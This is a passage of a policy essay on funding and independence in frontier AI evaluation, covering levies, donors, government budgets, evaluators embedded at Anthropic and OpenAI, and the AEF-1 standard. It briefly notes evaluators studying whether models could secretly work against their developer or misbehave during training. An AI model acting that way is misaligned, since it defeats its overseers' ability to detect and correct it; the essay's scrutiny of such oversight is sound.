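A central fund like Gujarat's could pay for AI evaluations. Suppose a law made six frontier developers pay \$20 million a year each, and an independent body spent the money on evaluations. The \$120 million would buy twelve of the \$10 million tests. A developer couldn't save money by refusing a test, because it would already have paid its share. Each test would be worth \$2.92 million to the developer in the worked example, so that developer would gain from a test if the delay cost it less than that.

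The amount of testing would then depend on the size of the levy and on what the independent body chose to test. Because that body would have no sales to lose, it might test too much, as a safety team without a launch target might.

The closest existing arrangement is small and voluntary. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than \$10 million for independent research, including evaluations. That would pay for about one inquiry of the kind METR priced at \$10 million. An outside institute ran the fund at first, but in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over its management.

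American banking shows how a compulsory pool can fail. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator, got its income from fees paid by the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could switch regulators by changing its legal form. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office in 2007. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the Office's income in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008, and a Senate investigation later found that the Office had been far too deferential to it. Congress abolished the Office in 2010.

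Funding for an AI pool would be even more concentrated. If each developer paid in proportion to its spending, one company might provide a third of the money. A compulsory levy would stop that company from withholding its share, but the rules would also have to prevent it from choosing its evaluator. A market of competing verifiers, which Andrew Freedman of Fathom favors, would recreate the old Gujarat system if each developer could pick its own verifier.

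### Donors

Philanthropy already pays for much of the independent testing of frontier models. METR's funding comes mainly from donations. Its listed supporters include several foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

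METR's budget has grown quickly. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced METR's first large grant, worth about \$17 million. The charity database GiveRadar puts its annual revenue at \$14 million. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR sought about \$15 million for 2026, split equally between three areas of work. It then raised commitments of \$71 million in six months of 2026.

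Donors can pay for tests that developers won't buy, because a donor may care about harm to strangers. A donor who valued everyone's gains and losses equally would pay for the \$10 million test if the developer would otherwise release the model untested. But donors also choose what gets tested. METR's supporters fund it to study whether developers could lose control of their systems, and no donor has given \$71 million to study whether chatbots misinform people about refunds. Even a well-funded charity has to compete for staff with the companies it studies. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that fundraising limits METR's hiring to some degree because AI companies offer such high pay.

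METR's record suggests that an evaluator that charges no fee can contradict a developer in public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI systems automating research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Anthropic had relied on a survey of too few staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

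METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the equivalent section of Anthropic's August report. This time METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But in both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. The reviews show that METR will criticise a developer's reasoning, but they don't show whether it would publish a finding that could stop a release.

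### Donors with interests of their own

A donor who funds an evaluator can have a financial interest in its results. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity funded by their investors paid for the inspectors.

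Suppose a donor owns \$1 billion of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator \$5 million a year. A damning report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the donor \$10 million, or two years of donations. The evaluator can be aware of this even if the donor never threatens anyone.

Bak-Coleman argues that the public may reasonably distrust the whole structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it. He doesn't identify any report that a donor changed. He expects the reply that some donors have put their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. These steps weaken the financial motive, but they don't remove friendships or the hope of another job in the industry.

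METR has responded to some of these concerns in its rules. Barnes wrote in the same post that METR was open to donations from employees of AI companies, within limits such as keeping them below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier company. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR applies this test to itself, so the result depends heavily on how honestly METR judges what that outsider would think.

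Donors can also push in the other direction. Leicht argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, that many prominent evaluators share their funders with groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations. Such rules would bring the evaluators more work, so opponents of regulation can say the evaluators have a reason to make models look dangerous. Leicht also thinks the media reward alarming findings, and that developers sometimes welcome them because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one.

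Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who was involved both in drafting California's SB 1047 and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht believes it arguably lost the bill a good deal of political support.

A donor's shares and campaigns might bias an evaluator in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out. Leicht proposes separating the people who test from the people who decide when tests are necessary. Evaluators would be ordinary businesses with less of a mission, and governments or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them. As in the Gujarat reform, the company being examined would no longer be the client. But the new clients would need enough money, or the evaluators would have to go back to selling their services to developers.

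### Taxpayers

A government can pay for tests that benefit the whole public, and its evaluators don't need a developer's repeat business. The UK's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year as of 2025. Congress provided up to \$10 million for CAISI, its American counterpart, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. In 2025 the European AI Office sought contractors for technical help with AI safety, with a budget of about €9 million.

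A government can increase funding for evaluations faster than donors can, but it can also cut that funding after an election. Officials who want the country's AI companies to succeed may prefer not to publicise a bad result. A private evaluator with a mix of donors is safer from this pressure. Governments can also pay private evaluators, as the UK institute and the European AI Office do with METR, but an evaluator that got most of its money this way would have to worry about its next grant.

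### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies began letting evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work there with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

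Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation.

Even narrow redactions can remove a lot. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and releasing it might make the race more dangerous. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the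 reasoning.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developer. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor training.

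Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot for which Transluce and its staff take no payment. OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace, and has to approve the people Transluce sends. They get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

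Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. It can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | What the developer can keep out of the report | How long it lasts |
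|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Sensitive details, through narrow redactions | Ongoing, while Anthropic allows it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Six weeks |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing for a team of six | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff | Four months |

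Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and a thread quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

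OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. The principles it published for outside evaluators in September included time to fix problems before the findings come out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible when a report describes an exploitable security hole, but harder to justify when customers are already relying on a model that the report shows to be unsafe.

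Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. He considers Goodfire's part close to contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the pilot's narrow scope and pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a skipped test would probably hesitate.

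OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

No law requires either company to keep its evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with bank examiners is weakest here, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges also doubts that METR would meet the independence standards for accountants, since METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

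### A standard for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness. METR's staff contributed to it, and Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. People involved in the project answered Bak-Coleman's first article by referring him to the standard. He read its 19 pages and replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

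AEF-1 covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they have just left such a job or hope to get one. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

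Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own list of disclosures. This supports both METR's claim to be open about its conflicts and his claim that the standard misses them. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but the evaluator still wants the job. A stronger rule would take that evaluator off the assessment.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations handle similar ties by letting a panel member connected to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the connection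 affects.

These gaps would be fairly easy to close. The Forum could add a period of several years before and after an evaluation, and ask about competitors, relatives and major donors. Few people are able to evaluate frontier models, and strict rules would exclude some of the best, so the evaluators can reasonably argue that disclosure is enough in minor cases. That argument is much less persuasive when an evaluator is negotiating a salary with the company they are evaluating.

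### Access as a form of payment

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with the prospect of future access, which an evaluator may want as much as money. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that has broader access, but they haven't settled the details. So Transluce will write its first report while hoping for better terms for the second. It has promised to disclose what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which makes a refusal more embarrassing for OpenAI.

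An evaluator that takes no fee from a developer can have the same incentive to avoid harsh reports as one with a contract. Suppose the developer gives an evaluator free model use, confidential information and help from engineers, worth \$3 million a year in total, and the evaluator expects this support to last two more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points, the report costs the evaluator \$1.2 million on average. The evaluator's accounts don't show this support as income from the developer.

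The free computing that developers give outside evaluators can by itself be worth more than the evaluators' salaries, as it was in METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI. If METR had bought that computing from OpenAI with its donors' money, about 95% of the inquiry's cost would have gone to the company it was investigating.

A donor could pay that bill. But no one outside the company can get access to an unreleased model, the records of a training run or the engineer who ran it unless the developer agrees. The developer also decides how long the evaluator has. METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 model than earlier ones, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

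Evaluators' need for access also influences which assessments they can offer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and confidential information, and each company approved what METR could disclose about it. METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies shaped the process, which let a company withdraw without the public finding out. That option may have encouraged more companies to take part, but a company that expected a bad result could also have used it.

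An evaluator can reduce this dependence by working with several developers, as METR does, so that losing one wouldn't end its work. It can also agree on the length and scope of its access before it starts, and report publicly if the developer later refuses access. Only a legal right of access would stop a developer from ending the arrangement. The European Commission has such a power under the AI Act, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside American companies. A pool of money would help much more under such a law, because the developer would then control neither the evaluator's income nor its access.
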